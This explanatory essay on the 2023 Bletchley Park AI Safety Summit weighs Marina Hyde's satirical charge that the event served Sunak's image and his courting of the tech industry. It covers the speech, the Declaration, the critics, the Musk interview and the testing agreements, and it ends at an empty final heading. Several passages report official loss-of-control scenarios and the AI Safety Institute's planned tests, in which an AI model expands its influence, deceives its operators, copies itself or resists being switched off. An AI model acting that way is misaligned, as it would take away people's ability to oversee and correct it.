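# Marina Hyde on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and Rishi Sunak's AI ambitions

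## Hyde, Sunak's speech and the summit

The AI Safety Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first global summit on the subject, and on its opening day 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. The Guardian satirist Marina Hyde is associated with the charge that the event served the government's image and its courting of the technology industry more than safety policy.

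### Hyde and the satirical column

Hyde got into journalism in her early twenties, when a temping agency sent her to answer phones on the showbusiness desk of the Sun, a tabloid newspaper. She joined the Guardian as a diary reporter in 2000, according to *Marina Hyde on the art of writing a column* (Turvill, 2022), and later wrote columns there on politics, sport and celebrity. By 2022 she had won the comment prize at the British Journalism Awards three times in a row. The 2019 judges praised her for finding "a different way of covering the same subject" as everyone else, according to *Guardian columnist Marina Hyde* (Tobitt, 2019).

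Hyde's last Guardian column appeared on 2 October 2026, according to the date on *Marina Hyde’s last Guardian column* (The Irish Times, 2026). News of Always On, her joint venture with the production company Goalhanger, followed ten days later. It consists of columns on Substack and a YouTube show, with more formats to follow, according to *Marina Hyde launches 'Always On' personal media brand backed by Goalhanger* (Tobitt, 2026).

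In the Irish Times interview *People like football and movies and pop music* (2022), Hyde said she thinks "really associatively". She always looks for what a political event resembles because she believes people like football and films but hate politics, and would rather take in politics through the things they like. Most of a column is jokes, followed by an abrupt switch to "a little serious bit at the bottom".

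In that interview, Hyde joked that Jacob Rees-Mogg, then business secretary, hates the nanny state but still has a nanny. The joke shows how such writing can persuade without making an argument. Hyde puts two facts side by side, and the pun leads the reader to see Rees-Mogg as a hypocrite, or at least as someone whose principles apply only to other people. Yet a reader could accept both facts and reject that conclusion, since employing a nanny has nothing to do with the reach of the state. Other jokes make no factual claim that anyone could check, such as her description of Boris Johnson as "an Oxfam donation bag torn open by a fox".

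Exaggeration works in a similar way. The satirist takes something that happened, enlarges one feature until it looks absurd, and relies on readers to know the news well enough to see where the exaggeration begins. The opinion underneath may still be sincere. Hyde told Turvill that some columnists play the contrarian but she does not: "It must be exactly what I think". She doubts that satire changes anything, and cites Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* as a great satire that changed nothing.

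An English court once had to decide how far readers take her jokes as fact. On 5 July 2008 the Guardian's Weekend magazine printed a spoof diary of the singer Elton John, "as seen by Marina Hyde". In it, the imaginary John describes his lavish annual ball for his AIDS charity and says that, after costs, "the leftovers go to my foundation". In reality, sponsors covered the costs, and the ball raised about £10 million that year. John sued for libel, arguing that readers would take the piece to mean he knew only a small part of the money reached good causes.

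In *Elton John v Guardian News & Media Ltd*, the judge, Tugendhat (2008), held that the words could not bear that meaning. No reasonable reader could think John had written the diary. The false attribution was irony, which Tugendhat defined as a figure of speech in which the intended meaning is the opposite of the words used. The Guardian's barrister had called the piece a form of teasing, and Tugendhat accepted his submissions, reasoning that a reader would expect such a serious accusation to be made explicitly, without humour, and in the news pages. He proposed to strike out the claim unless John put forward a different meaning. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Elton John loses landmark irony libel case*, took the ruling as support for newspapers' right to lampoon public figures.

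Tugendhat's preliminary view was that readers could find in the diary a real criticism of how John promoted the ball. Hyde said in evidence that she held the opinion the Guardian was defending, that the money spent on the party should have gone to the charity. A satirical piece can therefore get its figures wrong and still make a serious complaint. In a column about a prime minister, too, it makes little sense to fact-check the jokes, but the complaint and the real events behind it are worth checking.

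### Frontier AI and existential risk

The government said the summit's subject was frontier AI. Its discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published on 25 October 2023, defined the term as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that qualified in 2023 therefore stops qualifying as better ones arrive. At the time, the term mainly meant large language models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Developers train these models to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then train them further on smaller, selected datasets to steer their behaviour. The most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, so only a handful of companies made them. The paper was not about powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

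Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Officials described two ways people might lose control. They might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or an AI system might act to increase its own influence.

For that to happen, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions, or from misalignment, where a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Officials saw early signs in 2023 models of manipulation and hacking skills that could serve this purpose, but no system could yet sustain and copy itself across computer networks without help. The officials called the scenario "a hypothetical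 and hotly disputed risk", and recorded some experts' complaint that attention to it distracts from present harms.

A companion paper of the same date, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but added that many experts consider one highly unlikely. Such a threat would require systems to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and prevent people from switching them off. The specialists whom officials consulted also disagreed about when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, would first appear, with estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. Officials noted that many of those who expected it to arrive soon had a commercial interest in the technology. Neither paper was a statement of government policy.

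### The speech of 26 October 2023

Sunak spoke the next day at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began by saying that it would be easy to give a speech about AI's opportunities, but that the right speech was about its dangers. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of system "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He then quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had made earlier that year: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and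 nuclear war.

He immediately qualified this, saying that it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did happen, however uncertain and unlikely that was, and because many of the largest developers were themselves giving the warning. He also offered listeners "peace of mind" three times, twice with the promise that "we will keep you safe", and said he was "completely confident" that Britain was doing far more than other countries to protect its people.

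Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But his answer to the risks was "not to rush to regulate". He held a presumption in favour of encouraging innovation as a matter of principle, and he argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

The state would therefore learn to test the models itself. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute, which he called the world's first. It would test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Sunak relied on companies to cooperate rather than legally requiring them to submit their models, saying that they had "already trusted the UK with privileged access".

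The second part of Sunak's plan was the summit. He defended inviting China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. He also wanted a first international statement on the nature of the risks and a global expert panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the science.

The third and longest part of the speech was about the economy. Sunak said that leadership in safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment", and he listed Britain's attractions for technology firms, including its tax regime, its visas for entrepreneurs and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. He presented safety and investment as the same policy, saying that "the future of AI is safe AI".

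Press coverage that day noted the speech's darker passages. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, for the Spectator, a conservative magazine, Heale (2023) wrote that "Dr Doom" seemed an apt nickname at certain points. He also reported that some in Downing Street saw technology as a subject on which Sunak could gain politically, because he was fluent in it and other politicians were hesitant. Heale found the tone very different from Boris Johnson's boosterism.

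### The summit and the Bletchley Declaration

On 4 September, the government had published five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

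Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the meeting on 1 November, and King Charles addressed it by video. The Declaration came out the same day, while discussions continued. On 2 November a session of political leaders, AI developers and civil society representatives led to further agreements on testing new models and on a scientific report. The government launched the AI Safety Institute that day, and Sunak interviewed the entrepreneur Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House in London.

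The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is a couple of pages long. The participating governments begin with the benefits of AI and its existing uses in fields such as housing, employment, health and justice. They affirm that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy all need attention. They then turn to frontier AI, in which they include narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, a wider scope than the discussion paper's. They say substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from failures to keep a model in line with human intent, and they are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

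The governments mostly undertake to cooperate. They resolve to work together on safe AI through existing international bodies, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research and keep up a global dialogue. Their agenda has two strands. The first is a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. The second is a set of national policies, together with more transparency from developers, better evaluation and testing methods, and more public-sector expertise. National approaches may differ, and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The governments say that companies building unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage them to be open about their plans. These commitments are voluntary, and no law enforces them.

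In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release, Sunak called the Declaration "a landmark achievement". The signatories, besides the European Union, were:

- in Europe, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom;
- in the Americas, Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States;
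- in Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda;
- in the Middle East, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

The Declaration's strongest word for the possible harm from AI is "catastrophic". It does not use "existential" or "extinction", the word Sunak had quoted a week earlier. The governments set no level of capability at which a developer would have to stop, created no oversight body, and fixed no dates, though they hoped to meet again in 2024. The Declaration also does not mention military uses of AI.

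The lack of new law was deliberate. Donelan accepted that the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation", as Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, reported. Its purpose was to understand the risk better. According to the UK government's summary, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and others raised the idea that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The participants left both proposals for the next summits, which South Korea and France had agreed to host.

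## Hyde's charge and the critics who shared it

Because the charge weighs the government's image and its courting of the technology industry against safety policy, a critic has to show that the policy was thin as well as that Sunak enjoyed the publicity. Motives and results also need separate evidence, since a government could call a summit for sincere reasons and still get more publicity than regulation out of it.

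It is hard to establish what Hyde herself wrote about the summit. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank, mentions a suggestion that Sunak might look for a role in Silicon Valley if he lost the next election. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had already made that move. Gill cites a Guardian comment piece of 3 November 2023, whose headline calls the prime minister "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope". The citation gives no author, and Hyde's byline is unconfirmed. This account relies on Gill's report of the piece, not its text, and can draw from it only a joke about Sunak's awe of Musk and the suggestion about his next job. Support for the wider charge has to come from other critics' arguments.

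### The speech

Critics of Sunak's 26 October speech complained that he described grave dangers and then declined to regulate the companies creating them. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded the same day in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He said Sunak's argument that AI was too poorly understood for sensible laws ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

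Mittelstadt also thought Sunak had the order wrong. Lawmakers can decide what they want to protect before a technology arrives, as they did with non-discrimination law and with the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which set rules for automated data processing. If they wait, companies decide what is possible and governments can only limit the damage, which he called "the tail wagging the dog".

This is a good answer on the uses of AI that people already understood in 2023, such as software that helps to decide who gets a loan. It is less convincing on frontier AI. A law against discrimination can restrict a lender's software, but officials also needed a way to find out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Sunak's point was that the state needed testers for that. But he did not explain why building up that expertise should delay rules on the better-understood uses.

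Sunak had sounded keener on regulation in June, when he said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. By then the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had met him to discuss existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, found the October speech "curiously similar" to the views of big technology companies and their partners. She noted that researchers, many of them women, had warned about AI for years, but that politicians took an interest only when powerful men with industry ties raised concerns.

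The meeting shows that the companies had access to Sunak and that he did what they suggested, but not that he did it for their benefit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had raised the idea of an international summit, and many scientists with no company to promote shared the fear of extinction.

Geoff Mulgan, a British writer on public policy, has since argued that safety work could serve the industry even when the work is sound. In *The AI distraction playbook* (2026), he argues that dominant firms support research on model safety as a substitute for legislation, and that this research draws in talented people who might otherwise be drafting enforceable rules. He calls Bletchley a "prime example", but grants that the AI Safety Institute's testing is "important work". His argument depends on a trade-off between safety research and legislation, so the institute would not be a distraction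 if its findings later helped lawmakers write better rules.

### The guest list

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO and the European Trade Union Confederation, according to Ekklesia, a British news and comment site.

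The text on the TUC website begins with the government's claim that AI will transform people's lives, jobs and relationships. The signatories objected that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". The organisers' press release, Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), more bluntly described a "closed door event" at which a few corporations sought to shape the rules. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, also called the guest list "far from inclusive".

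Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had given a practical reason for keeping the guest list short, the technology news site Verdict reported. The venue was small, so only about 100 people could come, but the government had chosen it.

The list that officials published on 31 October had delegates from 27 countries, 40 technology organisations and 46 academic and civil society organisations, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*. These numbers do not suggest an industry takeover, and Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London and otherwise a critic, thought the government had listened to early complaints about a narrow range of interests. However, the figure of 46 combines universities with campaign groups, and a computer science professor does not represent call centre workers.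 The number of organisations is also weak evidence of who set the agenda.

Véliz accepted that executives could provide input, but thought their conflicts of interest were too serious for them to dominate the conversation. Peta Masters, a researcher at King's College London, saw a particular danger in relying on frontier developers for information. In the university's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), she worried that it was in their interests to "mystify non-specialists". A government that cannot judge a company's claims for itself is easily impressed by them, so her worry supports the government's decision to hire its own testers as well as the critics' view of the guest list.

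### The Declaration

Max von Thun, then Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, co-wrote a Guardian article called *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*. He and his co-author dismissed the Bletchley Declaration as a "vague joint communique" and pointed out that the summit's separate agreement on safety testing between governments and large AI companies was entirely voluntary. They wrote that neither had "any real teeth" and, worse in their view, that both gave powerful corporations a privileged place in the debate over regulation. They wanted governments to enforce competition law aggressively and impose tough duties on dominant firms.

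Nobody disputes that the commitments were voluntary. How much that matters depends on what 28 countries, including China and the United States, could have agreed to instead at a first meeting. Britain could also adopt Von Thun's remedies without a summit, so they are a clearer criticism of Sunak's domestic policy than of the Declaration.

Several Oxford academics made similar complaints in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. Véliz said the summit would be a success if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, but would have failed if all it left behind was "a few nice photos, a toothless and vague declaration, and well wishes". She thought President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, had done more. Keegan McBride, who lectured on AI and government, thought Britain had tried to set the rules for AI and failed because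 the American order and a parallel G7 process had undercut it.

The critics disagreed about what was wrong. Mittelstadt thought the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had therefore ignored a decade of work on the harms of existing systems. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, found that the Declaration stretched the term "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this was a tacit admission that the talk of existential risk had been too restrictive, or perhaps only "an attention-grabbing PR move to begin with". Both can be right, because Mittelstadt was describing the summit's focus and Tasioulas was describing the Declaration's wording.

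Felipe Thomaz, an Oxford professor of marketing, called the summit and the American order the result of a year's successful lobbying by the largest AI companies. He argued that mandatory approval before release would keep out small competitors. But the summit did not make approval mandatory, and if the measures had no teeth, as von Thun said, they could hardly have shut anyone out of the market. It is more plausible, though a more modest claim, that the large companies gained prestige and access.

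### The Musk conversation

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said there could be "nowhere more fitting" for the world to meet than Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing helped to crack the Enigma cipher. To announce his conversation with Musk, Sunak posted a video in which the "10" on the door of 10 Downing Street turned into the logo of X, Musk's social network. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the non-profit We and AI, told PoliticsHome, "I actually thought it was a joke."

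Stacey (2023) wrote in *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host* that British officials had "crowed for days" about attracting Musk. On the evening of 2 November, after closing the summit, Sunak interviewed him in London at Lancaster House, a mansion used as a set for the television drama *The Crown*. Villegas (2023) reported in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point'* that more than 300 business leaders attended. She wrote that the interview lasted 50 minutes, while Stacey put it at 40.

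Downing Street controlled the event closely. It kept television cameras out and released its own footage, according to the BBC's *There will come a point when no job is needed*. Journalists could not ask questions, though guests from the technology industry could. The Irish News (2023) reported that the conversation was not broadcast live and was played on X. A New Statesman writer in the room reported that the press sat in the back rows on one side, and called the event a "fawning, softball interview" on Musk's terms.

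The magazine Skeptic later published a transcript of most of the conversation. Sunak opened by quoting Bill Gates's praise of Musk's record as an innovator, then asked Musk why he had worried about AI for so long. He also asked what governments should do about the risks, whether they could build up expertise fast enough, and whether Britain should engage with China and could trust it. Musk called China's presence at the summit "essential". When Sunak asked about open source models, which anyone can download and modify, Musk leaned slightly towards them because outsiders can at least inspect them, but admitted that he did not know what to do when they approached human intelligence.

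These were sensible questions, and in places Sunak used them to defend his policy. Musk said that governments could do much good by understanding AI and alerting the public, even without firm regulations or enforcement powers. "Hopefully we can do better than that," Sunak replied, and he said officials needed access to models during training and before release. Yet the arrangement he had just announced was close to the one Musk described, since it gave Britain a body that could test models but did not legally oblige companies to submit them.

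When the talk turned to jobs, Sunak said AI was already creating them and that his task was to build an excellent education system. Paul Taylor, in the London Review of Books, read this as an attempt to steer Musk towards a reassuring answer. Musk instead predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and promised everyone a "universal high income", which Sunak called "a nice phrase". Musk also said AI would make "a great friend" and would benefit one of his sons, who had trouble making friends. Sunak called this surprising and "really interesting".

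Gill complained that Sunak let Musk's assertions about work and friendship "go unchallenged". The transcript supports this on friendship, but the criticism is slightly too strong on work. Henshall (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* that Sunak did object that work gives people meaning and purpose. Sunak also questioned Musk about his unorthodox approach to moderating content on X, and Musk defended leaving it to the crowd. Neither man mentioned a cartoon Musk had posted hours earlier, which mocked the countries at the summit for professing concern while racing each other to build AI.

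Much of the criticism concerned the spectacle. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, described Sunak as Musk's "personal chat-show host" and quoted him calling Musk "such a brilliant innovator and technologist". Chatham House, the foreign affairs institute, noted that an elected leader had come as "the questioner rather than the one with the answers". Criticism also came from the right, where *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in* (2023), in The Spectator Australia, questioned why a prime minister was asking a foreign billionaire how Britain should regulate AI before Parliament had considered it.

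Before the conversation took place, the plan for it made Stilgoe suspect that the government was more interested in "being seen to be involved" than in the questions that mattered to people. He said that a serious policymaker would have invited someone else. Clara Maguire, who ran The Citizens, a group that campaigns on democracy and disinformation, called the whole summit "a desperate play for attention ahead of an election year" in the group's *PM Sunak Debases Himself, His Country with Desperate Musk Chat*. She wanted Musk on stage to answer for the racism and electoral disinformation on X, not to appear as the prime minister's equal.

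The conversation is strong evidence that the government cared about its image and wanted Musk's approval, but we can infer little about policy from it, because the delegates had finished their work before it began. Some of its harshest critics also judged the summit separately. In The New European's *Sunak’s toadying interview with Elon Musk*, a columnist wrote that the summit "had been going quite well" until Sunak added Musk, and Data Center Dynamics described the summit's approach to risk as serious, if unfocused.

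### The job-interview theory

The most personal version of the charge, that Sunak was looking for work, began before the summit. The New European's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI* compared him to a middle-aged executive who expects to be made redundant and sets himself up as an expert in a lucrative field. On the day of the Musk conversation, James Moore joked in The Independent that any chance to impress "a potential future employer" was "purely coincidental". A Labour shadow minister told PoliticsHome that it was right to engage with Musk, but that an event promoting Sunak for a job on the American west coast was "sycophantic and desperate". *Labour accuses Sunak of angling for a post-No 10 job* (Stacey, 2023) reports that Labour was making the accusation openly by 4 November.

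The New European also published the best reasons for doubting the charge. Its columnist argued that looking too keen in public puts employers off, that Musk was too erratic to return the favour, and that other technology executives would not want to hire one of his fans. A simpler explanation was that Sunak "desperately wanted to do it". A columnist in The Portugal News (2023) added that Sunak did not need a job because his father-in-law was wealthy, and was "just an awkward nerd".

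The objection about money fails because the executive in the earlier New European piece was already rich and feared losing status. The other objections work better against the claim that Sunak wanted a job with Musk than against the claim that he was raising his profile across the industry. But none of the accusers offered a document or a witness. They inferred a motive from his manner on stage, which admiration or an election plan would also explain. In *How Rishi Sunak became the first Silicon Valley prime minister*, the historian Quinn Slobodian mentioned the possibility that Sunak saw X as a campaigning tool for 2024, before tracing his "fanboy-ish enthusiasm" for technology billionaires to older roots.

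Gill declined to guess what Sunak was thinking. He was more struck that people could see a Silicon Valley post as a suitable next step for a former prime minister. He thought such a move would have looked quite different only a few years earlier.

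## The case that the summit achieved something

The summit's defenders relied more on four other agreements, which Sunak presented on 2 November, than on the Bletchley Declaration, which few of them claimed was strong. Governments would test new AI models with the companies' cooperation, Britain would have a permanent AI Safety Institute, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair an international scientific report, and South Korea and France would host further summits. No law enforced these promises, though Britain could keep some of them alone.

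### Testing new models

Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, explained the case for government testing to MPs on 8 November, as recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it. Clifford thought this responsible, but said it had worked only because OpenAI had no significant rival. Once several companies were competing, he argued, each month of testing would delay a product's release. He added that companies lacked the knowledge of extreme cyber and biological threats that governments hold.

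Ten countries and the European Union took part in the testing agreement, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI. The text of the agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is cautiously worded. The participants recognised the importance of working together to test next-generation models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own testing. The companies acknowledged a responsibility to test their models but did not explicitly promise in the statement to hand one over. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, however, they agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

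When the MP Dawn Butler asked about access, Clifford said the agreement was not a law and in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but he believed they had entered it in good faith. Three leading developers had agreed in the summer to give the government's testers access, and officials were negotiating the detailed terms. The testers would use each model in the form the public would get. They had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up the model.

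Sunak faced the same question at his closing press conference. In LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he repeated that the government had to understand AI before legislating and added that passing laws takes time, but he also said "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary". In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, went further, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Sunak and his critics therefore disagreed more about how long the country could wait for laws than about whether it would need them.

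### The institute, the report and the next summits

The AI Safety Institute depended least on other countries. It grew out of the taskforce Sunak had already funded. Ministers promised in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Its first tests would examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack or acquire weapons, what harm it might do to society through bias or manipulation, and how easily people could bypass its safeguards. They would also look for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

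The institute had little power. It was "not a regulator", and it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its testing depended on access to the companies' systems. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the heads of the large developers welcomed the institute, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "poised to make important contributions", but none of them promised to hold back a model that did badly in a test.

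Still, Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared beside Clifford, told MPs that the institute's researchers had presented early findings at the summit's roundtables, though much of the work had not yet been peer reviewed. According to Clifford, one demonstration showed a model giving less ambitious advice when given cues that the user was working class. He offered this as evidence against some reports' suggestion that the summit had ignored bias.

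Britain commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, to produce the scientific report and agreed to provide his staff. The countries at the summit, including China, promised their support and were to nominate experts to an advisory panel. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without policy recommendations. Aaron Bell, another MP, worried that a report needing agreement from 28 countries would be out of date immediately. Clifford answered that it should appear within six months, just before the next generation of models.

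South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within those six months, and France agreed to host a full one after a year. Clifford said both had accepted on the understanding that the subject would be AI safety, but he left the scope to the hosts. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

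### Narrow aims, met

Gill wrote that, two weeks earlier, such a package would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". The government had organised the summit quickly, important delegates had confirmed very late, and American announcements on AI could have made Britain look lightweight. Clifford similarly told MPs that in the summer his team would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

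This is a generous test, because an organiser who expects little can easily exceed expectations. The result is good evidence that Sunak's officials did their job well, but it does not show whether the job was big enough. Gill himself called the aims "narrow" and the Musk conversation "oddly deferential", and he thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to lead. He also suspected that British influence had already peaked, since the United States and Europe could soon turn the voluntary arrangements into regulation.

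Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, saw the narrow focus as a reason for holding the summit. He explained in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that existing forums such as the G7 and the OECD either concentrated on other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the main forums. This is one of the defenders' best points, because it identifies something that another G7 meeting could not have added.

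Frank called the summit "a substantive contribution" to global AI governance, "perhaps unlike the Musk-Sunak conversation", but he said both had drawn attention to long-term risks and caused controversy. He also accepted much of the criticism of the guest list. Most of the civil society groups in town for the summit had met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley. Frank thought policymakers were underestimating how sceptical, and sometimes angry, such groups were.

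### The lesson of the internet

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that governments and technology companies had failed to hold a similar conversation when the internet was new. Its designers did not expect deliberate abuse, so they built it without security in mind, and the public now faces constant cyber-attacks as a result. He thought that talking about AI's risks early should help to avoid the same mistake.

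The comparison supports early attention to safety, but it does not show that a summit is enough. A conversation among the internet's designers would have helped only if they had built it differently afterwards. Martin wanted developers to make systems secure by design and to be liable if they did not, but nothing agreed at Bletchley made anyone liable. He answered that the meeting had created a group of officials and experts who would meet again, and that bureaucracies, including large technology companies, get things done when they have deadlines. He thought "summit" may have been the wrong word for what was "more a conference", because it led people to expect a binding text.

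Martin drew a second lesson from the internet, which supports the critics. Ten or twenty years earlier, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11". They focused on a catastrophe that never came and neglected the flawed software that allowed everyday theft and disruption. He feared that talk of extinction could similarly distract people from AI's present risks, and thought Sunak's message had "faltered slightly" on this point. He granted that the agreements contained little detail and that the large companies might use regulation to entrench themselves. But he thought the realistic alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all, since no other country had been competing to host a better one.

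### Clifford's answers to MPs

Clifford had an interest in defending the summit, because he had helped organise it and his company, Entrepreneur First, helps people found technology businesses, mainly in AI. His evidence is still useful because the MPs pressed him and Mian on the points that critics had raised.

Clifford justified the focus on frontier AI by its cost. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. He argued that more money generally produced more capable models, but not even their developers could predict what a new one could do, so governments needed to prepare before the models arrived. He rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because 2024 was only weeks away, and he counted bias as a safety issue.

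For the second day, officials invited the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They also invited Musk and Mistral, a young French company chosen to represent developers of open source models. Mian answered the complaint about civil society by saying that reports had "massively oversold" the split between campaigners worried about present harms and companies worried about extinction. That may be true of the groups that attended, but it does not answer the unions' objection that the workers most affected by AI had too little say.

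Clifford also denied that the large companies had captured the government. He said that anyone building something unusually powerful "should face unusual scrutiny", and that the giants, not small businesses, had to open their models to testing. This is a good reply to the fear that safety rules would shut out small competitors. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that the companies had gained influence, because scrutiny they could walk away from was a small burden in exchange for a seat beside the prime minister.

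Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, was more worried that Britain was not making new laws on AI. He asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings, from disrupting an election. Mian did not know. Clark pointed out that the previous day's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, had contained no AI bill, and that the next chance would not come until 2025. Clifford argued that regulators mostly needed more skills and staff, not more powers. Clark accepted that Clifford might be right, but thought the government should check.

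China's part in the summit had caused some confusion. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reported that China did not attend the second day. According to Clifford, two meetings took place at the same time. Sunak chaired one on testing for allied countries, and Donelan chaired another for ministers from all 28 countries, where China agreed to the scientific report. Officials had never planned to include China in the testing talks, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and such intrusive testing was only possible between countries that already cooperated on security.

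In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Matt Clifford described a global layer of agreement that he had always expected to be "thin" and a Western one that was becoming thicker. He thought China had been willing to talk partly because it felt behind in AI, and he was not sure it would have signed even the Declaration six months later.

Outside experts disagreed about how much China's signature mattered. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quoted Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, who said it would be a mistake to think the United States and China were "coming together on AI". Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China two weeks before the summit. Robert Trager of Oxford University replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while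 they were enemies. His example shows that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger, though the treaty, unlike the Declaration, imposed obligations.

### Publicity as a means

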